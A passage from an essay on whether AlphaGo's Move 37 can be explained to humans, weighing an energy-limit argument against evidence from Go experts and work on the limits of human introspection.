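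Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, takes the most pessimistic position, arguing that the energy available to a mind limits how complex a change it can grasp in a single step. To understand a much more powerful system's move, people would have to break it into steps that each fit within their limit, and for some strategies no such steps exist. In those cases, people could check that a move succeeded and memorise it, but never know why it worked. Li presents Move 37 as a definitive example and calls it the "decisive strategic pivot" of the game.

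The argument has a point, because nothing guarantees that every good strategy has a short explanation. But Li gives no evidence that Move 37 is one of the strategies that can't be broken down, and Wu's evaluation contradicts the claim that it was decisive. The physical limit is also far too high to matter here. Li's formula divides a mind's power by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. With the 20 watts that Li assigns to a human and normal body temperature, it allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, while a whole Go position takes fewer than 600 bits to write down. Human memory and attention have much tighter limits, which might well put some strategies out of reach, but finding out would take experiments on people, like the one with the grandmasters.

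#### Human masters can't state all their reasons either

Strong players can't fully explain their own moves, so demanding a complete explanation of AlphaGo's may seem unfair. Nisbett and Wilson report that artists, mathematicians and scientists describe themselves almost as bystanders to their best ideas. The mathematician Poincaré recalled that a solution came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. Wu likewise thinks Move 37 does not differ in kind from the surprising moves of top professionals, which often rest on intuitions that strong amateurs lack.

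Fan makes a related admission in the documentary when he says that humans reject the move as bad though "we don't know why". He probably overstates players' ignorance, and his remark isn't a general admission that they had always rejected such moves without a reason. They had a reason, the fourth-line territory, but no account of when it stops applying. The old rule therefore does poorly on some of the same tests as the explanations that replaced it, since players couldn't use it to work out which changes to the board would make the shoulder hit good.

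The objection is a good reason to apply the same standard to people and programs. If Lee had played P10 and explained it afterwards, his explanation would have needed the same checks, and Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that his account of how he chose the move might have failed them. The objection doesn't lower the standard for explanations of why a move was good, because those depend on the board position, whoever played it.

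An explanation of how a move was chosen would be easier to test for AlphaGo than for Lee. Lee could answer questions about his move, but the result and other people's comments had already affected his memory of it. DeepMind could load the position after move 36 into the program that played the match, remove the stone at K4, and see whether it still chose P10.
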